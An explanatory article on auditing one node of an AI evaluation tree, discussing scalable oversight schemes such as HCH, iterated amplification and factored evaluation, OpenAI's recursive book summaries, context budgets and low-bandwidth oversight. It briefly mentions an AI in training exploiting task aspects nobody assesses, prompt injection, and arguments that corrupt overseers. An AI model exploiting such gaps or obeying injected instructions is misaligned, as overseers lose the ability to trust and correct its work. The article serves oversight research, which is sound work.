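# Auditing one node of an evaluation tree: missing context and ambiguous subanswers

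## What an auditor of one node sees and what the verdict is meant to show

An evaluation tree is a way of judging something too large or too specialised for one person to judge alone. The main question at the top is split into subquestions whose answers would help settle it, and these are split further until they reach questions that someone can answer directly. Answers then pass back up the tree, as the person or AI model working on each higher question uses the answers to its subquestions to answer it.

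A node consists of a question, its answer, and the answers it received from the nodes below it. A parent node asks a subquestion, and a child node returns a subanswer. In a node audit, someone checks one node without reviewing the rest of the tree. AI safety researchers care about such checks because people increasingly have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot read in full. If a person can reliably judge any single node, a supervisor can check a sample of nodes, or only a disputed one, without reading the rest.

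### Why anyone splits a judgement

Some tasks are so large that one person can neither do them nor take in enough of the work to judge how well an AI system has done it, and the results may take years to appear. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call these tasks "beyond human scale" and give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. Other tasks involve material the judge can't understand, which for most people includes machine code.

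A tree replaces one unmanageable judgement with many smaller ones. Christiano and colleagues sketch how this might work for a choice between two designs for a public transit system. The person in charge asks which design is more useful, what each costs and what could go wrong with it. The question about usefulness is split further into questions about the needs of particular groups of riders, the likely capacity, and how often the system would be out of service. Someone still has to weigh the answers, which takes value judgements as well as facts.

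Four proposals give this idea a definite shape.

HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealised tree in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies in the same way. It defines what a person would conclude with almost unlimited help in thinking, though nobody could build it.

Iterated amplification, Christiano and colleagues' method, tries to train an AI model to approximate a very large tree. A person breaks a question into subquestions, copies of the model answer them, and the person combines the subanswers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the next round starts from the improved model. Their experiments used five algorithmic puzzles and a hand-written program instead of a person, so they did not test whether people can split real questions well.

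*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) introduced recursive reward modelling. In this method, a person trains an AI agent by rating its work, with help from agents trained earlier on narrower tasks. To rate a fantasy novel, the person might have those agents summarise the plot and check the grammar.

Factored evaluation comes from Ought, a non-profit that ran experiments on splitting up reasoning. Experts produce the answer, and only the checking is split up. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* gives the example of deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. A layperson cannot tell which of two experts gives the better advice, but can read ten forum posts and tell which of two summaries fits them. Answers to easy questions like this help to settle the harder ones above them in the tree.

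Trees of this kind grow quickly, and nobody wants to check a large one by rereading all of it. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes an extreme case in which 22 participants worked through 42 subquestions for more than two months without answering the top-level question. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI can replicate published AI research, covers 20 papers and has 8,316 requirements at the bottom of its trees. A judge grades each requirement separately.

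This is why auditing a single node is appealing. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that current oversight schemes assume that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. They doubt this holds for AI safety research, where experts will continue to disagree about some subtasks. They also mention the hope that, in a debate between two AI agents, a person could find the flaw by evaluating a single "load-bearing node", in which case the whole outcome would depend on one local verdict.

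### The parts of a node audit

Ought (2020) ran an experiment on film reviews that comes close to a pure example. An expert read a whole review, made a claim about it, and built a small tree of subclaims and quotations to support the claim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine it. Each step then went to participants who saw no other step. Those given the top step had to assume all the subclaims were true and estimate "how likely is the root claim to be true?" Those given a lower step judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim.

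The same parts appear in an invented case. A hospital needs a scanner, and scanner A comes with AI software that reads the images and reports whether the patient has a certain disease. The tree is small:

- Should the hospital buy scanner A? *Yes.*
  - How accurate is scanner A? *98%.*
  - Can the hospital afford scanner A? *Yes.*

An auditor of the top node reads the question, the two subquestions, the two subanswers and the node's own answer, then gives a verdict only on whether those subanswers justify that answer. The auditor takes the subanswers as given. If the true accuracy were 60%, the top node could still deserve a pass, because the mistake would be in the child, where a separate audit could catch it. The auditor of the top node can catch a bad inference or a missing subquestion. Leike and colleagues stress the danger of such gaps, since an AI system in training may do anything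 with an aspect of the task that nobody assesses. Here nobody has asked whether the hospital has staff who can run the machine, and an auditor might well fail the node for it.

The narrow view is deliberate. In the system that Ought presented in 2018, each question had its own workspace, and the person there knew only what came with the question and with the answers to its subquestions. Reasoning therefore could not depend on anything outside the record. Most such schemes also limit how much anyone at a node may read or spend. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the ideal as "mostly context-free" contributions from individuals who "don't know the big picture". "Mostly" is an important qualification, because few questions about hospitals, or anything else in the world, are entirely free of context.

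Drawing on earlier work, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that splitting a task can introduce new failures when a subtask loses its context or is under-specified. Both can happen in the scanner tree.

### Two ways for the scanner tree to go wrong

Suppose the hospital treats only children. Whoever wrote the top question knew this, but nobody told the person answering the child node. That person received only the question "How accurate is scanner A?", found the manufacturer's trial, which had enrolled adults, and answered "98%". An auditor of the child node sees that the figure matches the trial and passes the node. An auditor of the top node sees that the scanner is reported to be accurate and affordable, and passes that node too. Each verdict is consistent with the text the auditor saw, but the hospital may still buy a scanner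 that misreads its patients. This is called context loss, which means that the auditor or the answerer lacks information that would change the judgement.

The missing fact is realistic. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, a scoping review, reports that only 6 of 196 radiology AI tools approved by the US regulator had a specific paediatric authorisation in 2022. Even a label for children is weak evidence that a device was validated on them. Of 149 AI devices that carried one in 2024, only 28 had validation data that included any children, and for 99 there was no information on whether the data did. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* reports that 4.4% of AI devices on the US market have a specific label for patients aged 0 to 17.

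Now suppose instead that everyone knows about the children and that the trial enrolled children. The 98% could still be a percentage of either of two groups. The person at the child node may mean that the scanner detects the disease in 98% of the children who have it. The person at the parent may take it to mean that 98% of the children the scanner flags have the disease, which is a different quantity and can be much lower. Each of these is a reading, one definite meaning the answer can have, and the gap between what the child meant and how the parent uses it is a drift in meaning.

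The problem here is in the interface between parent and child, which consists of the question sent down and the answer sent up. An interface is underspecified if it can be read in two or more ways and the verdict depends on which reading is chosen.

### A test for missing context

Every text leaves something out, so the auditor needs a way to say which omissions matter. A text is self-contained if the correct verdict on what the auditor sees equals the correct verdict on the same text plus the omitted context. Write *T* for the visible text, *C* for the omitted context and *V* for the correct verdict. Then *T* is self-contained when

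*V*(*T*) = *V*(*T* + *C*).

The child node in the scanner tree fails this test. An auditor who sees only the visible text should pass the answer "98%", but an auditor who also knows that the patients are children should not, because a trial on adults doesn't support that answer for children. If the omitted fact had been the colour of the hospital's walls, the verdict would have stayed the same and the node would have been self-contained.

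The idea comes from fact-checking, where systems often split a long AI-written answer into single claims and check each one separately. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, argue that missing context is a problem only if restoring it would change the verdict from true to false or the reverse. They object to the usual approach, in which annotators decide whether a claim seems understandable by itself, and two of their examples show why. "John Smith supports government regulations" seems clear, but it came from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, so a checker who finds Smith opposing healthcare regulation may wrongly mark it false. The other claim says that "the court" helped to secure George W. Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount. It doesn't name the court, but this does no harm because only one court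 fits the description.

Metropolitansky and Larson compare the verdicts that a fact-checking system actually reaches, whereas the definition above concerns correct verdicts, so an auditor's mistake about a complete text does not count as missing context. This difference matters in practice. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI judges look for violated criteria in answers with planted faults. The criteria formed a tree, and the judges saw each one either alone or with the chain of broader headings above it. The headings helped in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points. Yet even with them, the judges found exactly the right set of violations in at most 42% of cases, so most of their failures must have had a source other than missing headings.

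An auditor who sees only the node cannot apply this definition, because it requires comparing the verdicts reached with and without the missing text. Someone who has both versions must make the comparison. Metropolitansky and Larson remark that the flaw in the John Smith claim became apparent only after the fact-check. The definition also doesn't cover the reasons for the verdicts. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine the claim that a man named Miller "has been described as an architect", cut from a sentence about the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A search might turn up a John Miller who designs buildings. The claim would then be judged true with or without its context, but without it the reason would be absurd. A matching verdict is therefore not enough when the parent node will use the reasoning as well as the result.

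### Missing information and multiple readings

Missing context and ambiguity are different faults, and either can occur without the other, though a missing fact is often the one that would have told the reader which meaning to choose. The John Smith claim has lost context but is not ambiguous in any ordinary sense, because a reader knows what the words mean and lacks only the context that limits them. Metropolitansky and Larson give an example of the opposite case, a sentence that credits AI with advances in "renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B". This could mean that both companies made progress in both fields or that each made progress in one. If the surrounding text says that A builds solar panels and B reduces farms' water use, most readers will settle on one field each. If it says only that both are "environmental pioneers", a reader with all the context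 may still not know which meaning is intended.

Linguists define ambiguity more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) reserves the term for expressions with several legitimate meanings, such as "bat", and separates it from lack of detail. "My aunt" could refer to a mother's sister or a father's, but "aunt" has a single meaning. By that standard, "98% accurate" may be closer to "aunt" than to "bat". For an auditor, the distinction matters less than whether the verdict depends on which interpretation is chosen. An unstated detail does the same damage as a word with two meanings if parent and child differ on it.

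A verdict on one node can therefore support a judgement about the tree only under two conditions:

1. The question and the subanswers are self-contained.
2. Parent and child share one reading of the question and of the answer.

When both hold, a correct pass means that the node's answer is justified if its subanswers are true, and the audits of the child nodes can then check those subanswers. Ought's film-review experiment relied on this chaining when it counted a claim as true only if the judges found every step in its tree likely to be valid. The second condition is easier to overlook, because auditing each node separately can miss its failure. One auditor passes "98%" at the child node, reading it as the share of sick children whom the scanner detects. Another passes the decision to buy, reading "98%" as the share of flagged children who are sick. Both judged their node correctly as they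 understood it, but the second auditor relied on a different claim from the one the first approved.

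## Choosing what the node's answer is judged against

The auditor at the top of the scanner tree asked only whether the subanswers justified buying the machine. The auditor could instead have read the manufacturer's trial and the hospital's accounts and asked whether the hospital really should buy it. An auditor can ask either question at any node with children, because the subanswers stand in for material that the person at the node did not examine, such as a clinical trial or the chapters of a book.

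The auditor can check whether the answer makes good use of the subanswers (an *input standard*) or whether it is true of the underlying material (a *source standard*). An answer can pass one and fail the other, so the auditor has to choose a standard before giving a verdict.

### How OpenAI judged summaries of books

In the best-documented case, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). The model could take in only 2,048 tokens at once (a token is a word or part of a word), so a program cut each book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and continued until a single summary covered the book. The resulting trees usually had height 3, meaning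 there were three levels of summaries of summaries above the passages.

Paid labelers provided training feedback by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two model summaries based on accuracy, coherence and coverage of what was important. They compared each summary only with the text the model had received for that step. At the bottom of the tree, this was a passage from the book. Everywhere else, it was a set of shorter summaries, and labelers were told to judge the new summary against those even where they differed from the book.

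Working on single steps of the tree was attractive mainly because it saved time. A labeler needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as a single step took. Wu and colleagues estimated that in the time spent on 100,000 examples and comparisons, labelers could have summarised at most 2,000 books.

They would have preferred something closer to a source standard. In an appendix, they describe an arrangement in which a labeler judges a summary of five chapters by how well it summarizes those chapters, using the lower summaries only as an aid. Both the labeler and the model could turn to the original text when needed, for example when two summaries contradicted each other. An assistant model that could answer questions about the text would have made this arrangement even more attractive. But GPT-3's short context ruled the arrangement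 out, since even the lowest summary of summaries covered 6,000 to 7,800 tokens of the book, three to four times what the model could read. They began with the simpler version also because the alternative would have complicated the software and made the labelers' work harder.

### A dance that became a marriage proposal

One of their examples shows what the simpler version can miss. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that it was for "her hand in marriage".

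Suppose the summary one level up reports a marriage proposal. An auditor using the input standard should pass it, because the summary below mentions marriage. A summary of the whole book, further up, could repeat the proposal and pass for the same reason. An auditor using the source standard would fail both, but only after reading the chapter around the original 600-token passage. The passage alone might not be enough, since it misled the model in the first place.

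The two standards are closest at the passage itself, because the input there is the book's own text. But the passage is not self-contained, so a labeler who reads only that passage may well agree with the model even when it is wrong. Every node in the tree can therefore pass its audit while the summary at the top is false.

Disagreement can also run the other way. These invented cases cover the four combinations:

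| Summary from the child | Parent's summary | Input standard | Source standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| He asks her to dance. | He asks her to dance. | Pass | Pass |
| He asks for her hand in marriage. | He proposes marriage. | Pass | Fail |
| He asks for her hand in marriage. | He asks her to dance. | Fail | Pass |
| He asks for her hand in marriage. | He proposes and she accepts. | Fail | Fail |

A model trained on the novel could produce the third row's answer from memory. Labelers in the OpenAI study saw similar behaviour. One reported that the model had used the fact that Leia is Anakin Skywalker's daughter in *Star Wars*, which the passage did not mention. Such an answer is true, but nothing the node received supports it. Memory can also lead to wrong answers. When the researchers renamed many characters in a *Harry Potter* book, the model still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort",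 a name the altered text no longer used.

### What an auditor gains and loses with each standard

The input standard limits the work needed for each verdict and assigns each error to the node that made it. Ought's film-review experiment relied on this standard, and work on mathematical reasoning gives more direct evidence that it can help a checker. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta et al., 2025) has language models look for mistakes in step-by-step solutions. It distinguishes a *native error*, a mistake in the step itself, from an *accumulation error*, a valid step that rests on a faulty earlier one.

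Their method first identifies each step's premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. A model then checks the step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against those premises alone. Finally, a search through the links between steps marks every valid step that depends on a faulty one, since the earlier checks would let such steps pass. This method identified errors 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately than giving a model the entire solution so far and asking it to classify the next step.

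Mathematics suits this approach because a step's premises can contain everything needed to verify it. The lower-level summaries of a book don't contain everything needed to judge the top one. If every bottom summary is true of the book and every higher summary states only what its inputs support, the top summary will be true, but it may still leave out what matters most. Wu and colleagues imagine a novel in which love or resentment builds up through small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. A labeler would be right to approve each chapter summary that omits its detail. The final summary would then miss a main theme even though no node was at fault, and only someone who had read the novel would be in a position to notice.

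Poor inputs also make the input standard harder to apply. The labelers agreed with each other less often when they found the input summaries less coherent. They also often worked through the opening passages of a book in one sitting to save time, so they knew more of the earlier story than the model did. Some of their verdicts may therefore have unintentionally drawn on the source. The researchers later listed this difference in context among their mistakes.

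A source standard avoids the inherited errors but makes blame harder to assign. If the marriage proposal is passed up to the root of a tree of height 3, one misread passage makes four nodes fail, although three of them only repeated what they had received. Penalising the model for those three would punish it for not knowing something it had no way to find out. The source standard can also hide bad reasoning, as in the third row of the table, where a parent ignores its subanswers and happens to be right.

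### Why the whole-book ratings were lower

For their final test, Wu and colleagues did use a source standard. They took 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model had not seen in training, and had two labelers read each book, write their own summaries, and then rate each other's and the model's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. The whole-book ratings were also significantly lower than the ratings for any individual task in the tree.

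The researchers explain that difference by saying that errors from every level accumulate in the final summary, and many of those errors have nothing to do with missing context. The labelers complained most often that the model confused characters and attributed actions to the wrong person, which can happen with all the relevant text in view. Condensing a whole plot is also a different task from condensing one passage. For these reasons, the difference does not measure the effect of hiding the book from the labelers.

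A later framework separates the possible causes. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, consider a system that splits a long text, has a model process each piece, and merges the results. They write the share of the ideal score that the system keeps as a product:

*ρ*(system) = *ρ*(task) × *ρ*(merging) × *ρ*(model).

- *ρ*(task) is the share left after the split, even if every piece gets the best possible subanswer and the best available method merges them.
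- *ρ*(merging) is the share of that result which the actual merging model keeps when it receives those ideal subanswers.
- *ρ*(model) is the share that survives when the actual, imperfect subanswers replace the ideal ones.

If each factor were 0.9, the system would keep about 0.73 of the ideal score. Context lost in the split mainly lowers *ρ*(task), while an input standard measures the quality of the merging. The whole-book ratings reflect all three factors combined, which the OpenAI study did not measure separately.

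One task in Xu, Zhu and colleagues' experiments also shows when an input standard can reveal that something is missing. The task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list, so a model working on one piece must return the two smallest numbers in that piece. If each model returns only the second-smallest number in its piece, an auditor can see that these subanswers cannot settle the question. The labelers of book summaries rarely had such a clue, because plausible summaries don't show what their writers left out.

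### Passing earlier summaries along

A passage from the middle of a book might make little sense alone, so the OpenAI researchers also gave the model summaries from the same level of the tree, covering as much of the preceding text as would fit. Someone summarising pages 5 and 6, for example, would also read the end of the summaries of pages 1 to 4. Early tests showed that this helped. Adding the earlier text in full worked less well, because the model's context was too short to make use of it.

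Adding earlier summaries to the input gives the model more context without rewriting the passage to stand alone. If an earlier summary mentioned a ball, both the model and the labeler might realise that the request was for a dance. But this helps only if the missing context comes earlier and the summaries keep it. In a mystery, a later chapter may reveal why an early detail mattered, and by then the early summary may have dropped it. Summaries can also pass on mistakes. If one wrongly reports a marriage proposal, the model may read the following passages as being about an engaged couple.

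### What longer context windows have changed

The context limits that ruled out OpenAI's preferred arrangement have largely gone. The specification page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens, and the page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a context window of 1 million. A book cut into 200 passages of 600 tokens is about 120,000 tokens, so an AI auditor can now receive the whole book with the summary. Such models are also very good at finding things in long texts. In September 2026, the programmer Simon Willison noted that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's test of retrieving hidden passages from texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% on texts up to twice that length.

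Judging a summary takes more than finding a passage. *SCOUT* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks on which models with near-perfect retrieval still failed to combine evidence scattered across a document. The closest test of a source standard is *LongNovel* (2026), in which models decide whether a summary is faithful to a stretch of a novel. Its score averages the share of faithful summaries that a model accepts and the share of faulty ones that it catches, so guessing would score 50%. When the stretches grew from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 75.5% to 67.0% and GPT-5.2-chat fell from 78.5% to 74.0%, but DeepSeek-v4-flash rose from 78.5% to 83.0%. Even DeepSeek-v4-flash misjudged about one summary in six at 100,000 tokens. The test had only 100 summaries of stretches that long, and it did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

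Splitting the source check into small pieces brings back some of the tree's problems. In the same benchmark, one method compared each short segment of a summary with the most relevant part of the novel and accepted the summary only if every segment passed. On stretches of 64,000 tokens, this lowered DeepSeek-v3's score from 68% to 51%, which is close to guessing, and raised GPT-5.2-chat's from 81% to 83%. DeepSeek-v3 probably did worse because more separate judgements give a weaker checker more chances to make a mistake that decides the verdict.

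Having the source in view also doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarise 25 famous books, once with the full text and once from memory. The full text usually led to the more complete summary. But for *Ulysses*, the summaries from memory usually scored higher, and for *The Count of Monte Cristo* they scored higher by a wide margin in some of the tests. The scoring models compared pairs of summaries without seeing the book, so the scores show which summary contained more, not which was more accurate. Still, when an auditor gives a model a famous book and asks for a verdict, the verdict may rest partly on memory.

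Other studies have tried something close to what OpenAI wanted in 2021, keeping the summaries but making the original text available. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, had Llama 3.1 models merge summaries with extracts from the source alongside them. They checked the resulting claims by hand for one novel:

| What the model merged | Claims that were correct |
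|---|---|
| Summaries with extracts | 72.7% |
| Summaries alone | 59.1% |
| Extracts alone | 48.8% |

One novel is weak evidence, but an automatic comparison with expert summaries of 194 books ranked the three methods in the same order. Extracts alone did badly because they tended to focus on minor details such as casual dialogue. The summaries showed what was important, and the extracts helped with factual accuracy.

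*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a model that keeps a long text outside its context window, searches it with code, and calls itself on selected excerpts. With GPT-5, this method beat compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary, by a median of 26% across the benchmarks. Similarly, with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave its coding agent Codex a way to retrieve earlier context when the window fills, where previous models had relied on compaction. These systems carry out tasks rather than audit them, but they suggest that an auditor could start from the subanswers and open the source only where something seems doubtful.

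### Choosing a standard and stating it

An auditor should usually begin with the input standard, because it takes little effort to apply and any failure it reveals comes from the node under review. Passing it is enough if other auditors will check the children, those who check the bottom nodes have enough context, and omissions are not a serious danger. Otherwise the auditor should also use the source standard, especially when someone is about to act on the answer.

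Checking a node's answer against the original text doesn't always require reading all of it. The auditor can trace the most important claims down the tree to that text and read enough around each one to be sure of its meaning. Omissions are harder to find because there is no claim to trace, so someone has to read the source itself, or at least a sample of it.

The verdict should name the standard and the material the auditor read, since a bare "pass" could mean either that the answer follows from that material or that it is true. For the invented summary of *Pride and Prejudice*, an auditor who read only the lower summaries might write, "This follows from the summaries below. I have not checked the novel." After reading the chapter, the auditor could write, "This follows from the summaries below but is false of the novel, where the request is for a dance. The mistake began in the summary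 of the passage." The second verdict shows which node needs correcting, and the parent keeps its pass because its answer follows from the summaries it received.

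## Setting a context budget: how HCH-style schemes limit and pass information

Because opening the source takes time, most schemes modelled on HCH give each node a context budget, which limits how much the person or model there may read, ask or spend. Too small a budget can exclude a fact that would change the verdict. The auditor often works under a similar limit, which affects what an audit can find.

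### Reasons for a limit

One reason is that training a model to imitate human reasoning takes many recorded examples of people doing it, and ten-minute examples are much easier to collect in bulk than examples lasting months. Ought knew of only one concrete way to turn deliberation into training data, which was to have people work through "explicit actions in narrow contexts". A model can learn these small steps, and a tree can repeat them as often as a question requires.

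In Ought's thought experiment, a person has 15 minutes at a computer. Most people can look up facts and do sums in that time, but they can't learn an unfamiliar field of physics. Suppose the person gets 100 assistants, all copies of that person, who also have 15 minutes each but run so fast that their answers arrive at once. If each assistant then gets 100 more, the person has 10,100 helpers, none of whom thinks for longer than 15 minutes. It is an open question whether they could explain the physics.

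The other reason to limit context is security. In *Universality and security amplification*, Paul Christiano, who devised HCH, defines an "attack" as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively. A clever argument for sabotage might do this to a person. Adding more copies of that person gives no protection, because every copy that reads the argument will fall for it, and a corrupted copy can repeat it in its own answers. Language models already have a simple weakness of this kind, called prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions contained in a document it reads. If each copy sees only a small piece of any input, a long persuasive argument may never reach any copy in full.

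The effort of reading long inputs matters less now that a model can read an entire novel in one pass, although people read no faster than before. Larger context windows don't improve security, because a longer input leaves more room for an attack.

### Subcalls that draw on the parent's budget

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* starts from a single worker, *H*, who has 15 minutes for a short task *x*. Alone, she can solve only what fits into that time. A simple improvement is a sequence of workers, each of whom receives the task, the number of calls remaining and the previous worker's notes. For three workers, this is

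*f*(*x*, 3) = *H*(*x*, 0, *H*(*x*, 1, *H*(*x*, 2, "init"))).

The innermost worker goes first, with an empty page and two calls remaining. The outermost goes last and gives the answer.

In a recursive scheme, a worker can send subquestions (subcalls) to other workers, who can make subcalls of their own. A worker asked for 351 × 5019 might ask a second worker for 300 × 5019 and a third for 51 × 5019, then add the results. If nothing limits the number of calls, the scheme is HCH.

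A real system needs a limit and a way to enforce it. Ought attaches a budget to each workspace. A worker who makes a subcall states how much of her budget it may use. The reply includes the amount used, and the system deducts that amount from her budget. A child can therefore never use more than its parent allowed, but the parent must estimate how much a question will need before knowing what answering it involves.

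Waiting for a subcall causes another difficulty. If the worker's clock keeps running, the whole tree has to finish within her 15 minutes. If it stops, she gains extra time to think. Ought preferred to stop the clock and give the workspace to a new worker after each subcall, with written notes as the only memory. This keeps everyone's contribution short, but a node with four subcalls needs five workers, and each has to read the workspace from the beginning.

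### Passing a text on without reading it

Under these rules, a worker still has to be able to read any text she is given within her 15 minutes. Nobody could ask for help sorting a list of a million numbers, because the first worker could not read the whole list in that time. A pointer solves this by letting a label such as [1] stand for the text. A worker who receives "Summarise [1]" can open the label or pass it to someone else unopened. If [1] is a book, opening it might show only the first few sentences and a pointer to the rest, so that she can read it a little at a time.

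If a worker chooses a subquestion without opening the pointer [1], she would have chosen the same one whatever [1] contained. Ought points out that a system can store her choice and reuse it for other texts. An auditor should therefore pass such a step only if it would be acceptable for every text that [1] could point to. "How accurate is the device described in [1]?" is a reasonable subquestion for any device, but a worker who answers "98%" without opening [1] should fail because that answer is correct for only some devices.

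### Follow-up messages to fixed copies

In the simplest version of HCH, a child answers once and the exchange ends. Strong HCH lets a parent send follow-up messages, and it allows pointers to agents as well as to texts. For example, a parent might ask a fresh helper, @1, how accurate the scanner is and receive "98%" along with a new pointer, @2, to the helper as it is after that exchange. The parent can then ask @2 what the 98% is a percentage of. The parent can also ask @1 a different question, and the answer won't be influenced by the first exchange because @1 has no memory of it.

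Each message creates a new version and leaves existing ones unchanged. This makes a worker's duty easy to state. In Ought's words, it is to "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." It also helps an auditor, because if workers could edit shared documents, a change in one branch might affect a distant node without passing through its parent, and the auditor could not tell from that node's record what had happened.

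Nobody can save a person's state and return to it, as software can with a model's. In a tree of human workers, Ought would instead have different people stand in for the versions of a worker and rely on the written workspace to give them a similar understanding. So the person asked to clarify "98%" may not be the one who wrote it, and may have to guess its meaning from the same ambiguous text as the parent.

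### Meta-execution

Pointers hide long texts, but a worker must still read the question addressed to her. Meta-execution, another of Christiano's proposals, removes that requirement. Instead of asking a worker for her next action, it has a second tree of workers work out what that action should be. The first worker's situation is behind pointers, so the second tree can examine a question piece by piece without anyone reading all of it. In Ought's illustration, #1 is a question that "starts with word #2 and continues with words #3". Opening #2 reveals a word that begins with letter #4, and opening #4 reveals "R".

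In Christiano's scheme, viewing an object or sending a message uses one operation from an agent's budget, which in his example starts at a billion. An agent who expects a reply to a message also transfers part of their budget to the recipient, who can return what is left. An agent with no budget left must reply immediately, but can reply with an error message that asks for more. These error messages are useful to auditors, because a guess from an agent who ran out of budget may otherwise look like a considered answer.

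### A budget of 20 units across three levels

The same accounting works for the scanner tree, starting with 20 units. The person at the top has two pointers, [trial] and [accounts]. Opening [trial] shows a cover page and two more pointers, [methods] and [results].

| Who acts | What they do | Units they have left |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Asks "How accurate is scanner A, according to [trial]?" Pays 1 and transfers 9. | 10 |
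| Middle | Opens [trial]. Pays 1. | 8 |
| Middle | Asks "What share of the sick patients in [results] did it detect?" Pays 1 and transfers 3. | 4 |
| Bottom | Opens [results]. Pays 1. | 2 |
| Bottom | Replies "98%" and returns 2. | 0 |
| Middle | Now has 6. Replies "98%" and returns 6. | 0 |
| Top | Now has 16. Asks "Can the hospital afford scanner A, according to [accounts]?" Pays 1 and transfers 5. | 10 |
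| Second helper | Opens [accounts], pays 1, replies "Yes" and returns 4. | 0 |
| Top | Now has 14. Answers "Yes, buy it." | 14 |

The whole tree used 6 units. The middle worker could have learned that the trial enrolled only adults by opening [methods] for 1 unit, when she had 6 to spare. She didn't open it because nobody had told her that the patients were children. Asking about accuracy "in children" would have helped where a larger budget would not, and it uses the same 1 unit.

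The middle worker also left out context when she passed her answer up. She had asked what share of sick patients the scanner detected, but she reported only "98%", which the person at the top could misread.

### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight

William Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day and reads as much of the input as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer responds only to inputs from a fixed, finite set and has to pass everything else along unread. High-bandwidth oversight is easier to try today and uses common sense, but Christiano's security argument requires low-bandwidth oversight.

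He offers a guess about how small the inputs would have to be. He would feel "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries not to contain an attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and he is unsure where between them attacks would begin. He was imagining queries drawn at random and a careful overseer who had been briefed on the risks. Saunders treats the same numbers as sizes of the input set, which makes them easier to picture. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible phrases of *m* words is

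10,000^*m* = 10^(4*m*).

The safe figure of 10⁸ allows 4*m* = 8, or two words. The unsafe figure of 10³⁰ allows 4*m* = 30, or seven whole words. Ordinary English is much more predictable than an arbitrary string of words, so more of it fits, and Saunders gives a range of 10 to 38 words for typical text. "How accurate is scanner A?" would fit, but a paragraph about the hospital and its patients would not.

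The advantage of the lower figure, 10⁸, is that people could test it. Christiano calculates that one person generating a query every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce 2 million. He suspects that people who chose queries with a little skill would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. Ten people's queries would then be equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random ones a year, a range that includes 10⁸. Even at 2 billion a year, testing 10³⁰ would take 5 × 10²⁰ years.

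Because the input set is finite, someone could also record the overseer's response to every input and replace her with a lookup table. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a task could be done by consulting such a table many times should equally doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it.

### Why the security argument needs context loss

The argument in *Universality and security amplification* works only if splitting a question produces simpler ones, until the pieces are too simple to contain an attack. Christiano measures the complexity of a question *Q* as

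*k*(*Q*) = −log *μ*(*Q*),

where *μ*(*Q*) is the probability of getting *Q* from a particular random procedure. Half the time, this procedure generates a question and then picks one of the *N* subquestions that arise in answering it. A subquestion *Q′* can come from many parents, *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on, and it inherits some probability from each:

*μ*(*Q′*) ≥ Σ *μ*(*Q*ᵢ) / 2*N*.

The subquestion "When did this event happen?" might come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. This bound guarantees that *Q′* is simpler than its actual parent if that parent accounts for less than 1/(2*N*) of the combined probability of all the possible parents. With *N* = 16, the threshold is 1/32. For the guarantee to hold, someone who reads only the subquestion must have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing its parent, so the split has to discard about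 5 bits of information (2⁵ = 32).

Christiano is sure that this is not the right definition of complexity, and a subquestion can also be simpler for other reasons. Still, the calculation shows a conflict between security and context. The argument for security works better the less a question reveals about its parent, but the question may then omit needed information, such as the fact that the patients are children.

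### What an auditor can tell from such a node

The auditor of one of these nodes might see the question, the pointers the worker opened, her messages and the replies, and her remaining budget. The auditor can then judge whether her next step was sensible, whether she answered a question about a text she never opened, and whether she ran out of budget, but can't see what the unopened pointers contain or why the parent asked the question. The auditor could open those pointers, but in a low-bandwidth tree this would expose the auditor to material the scheme keeps from workers.

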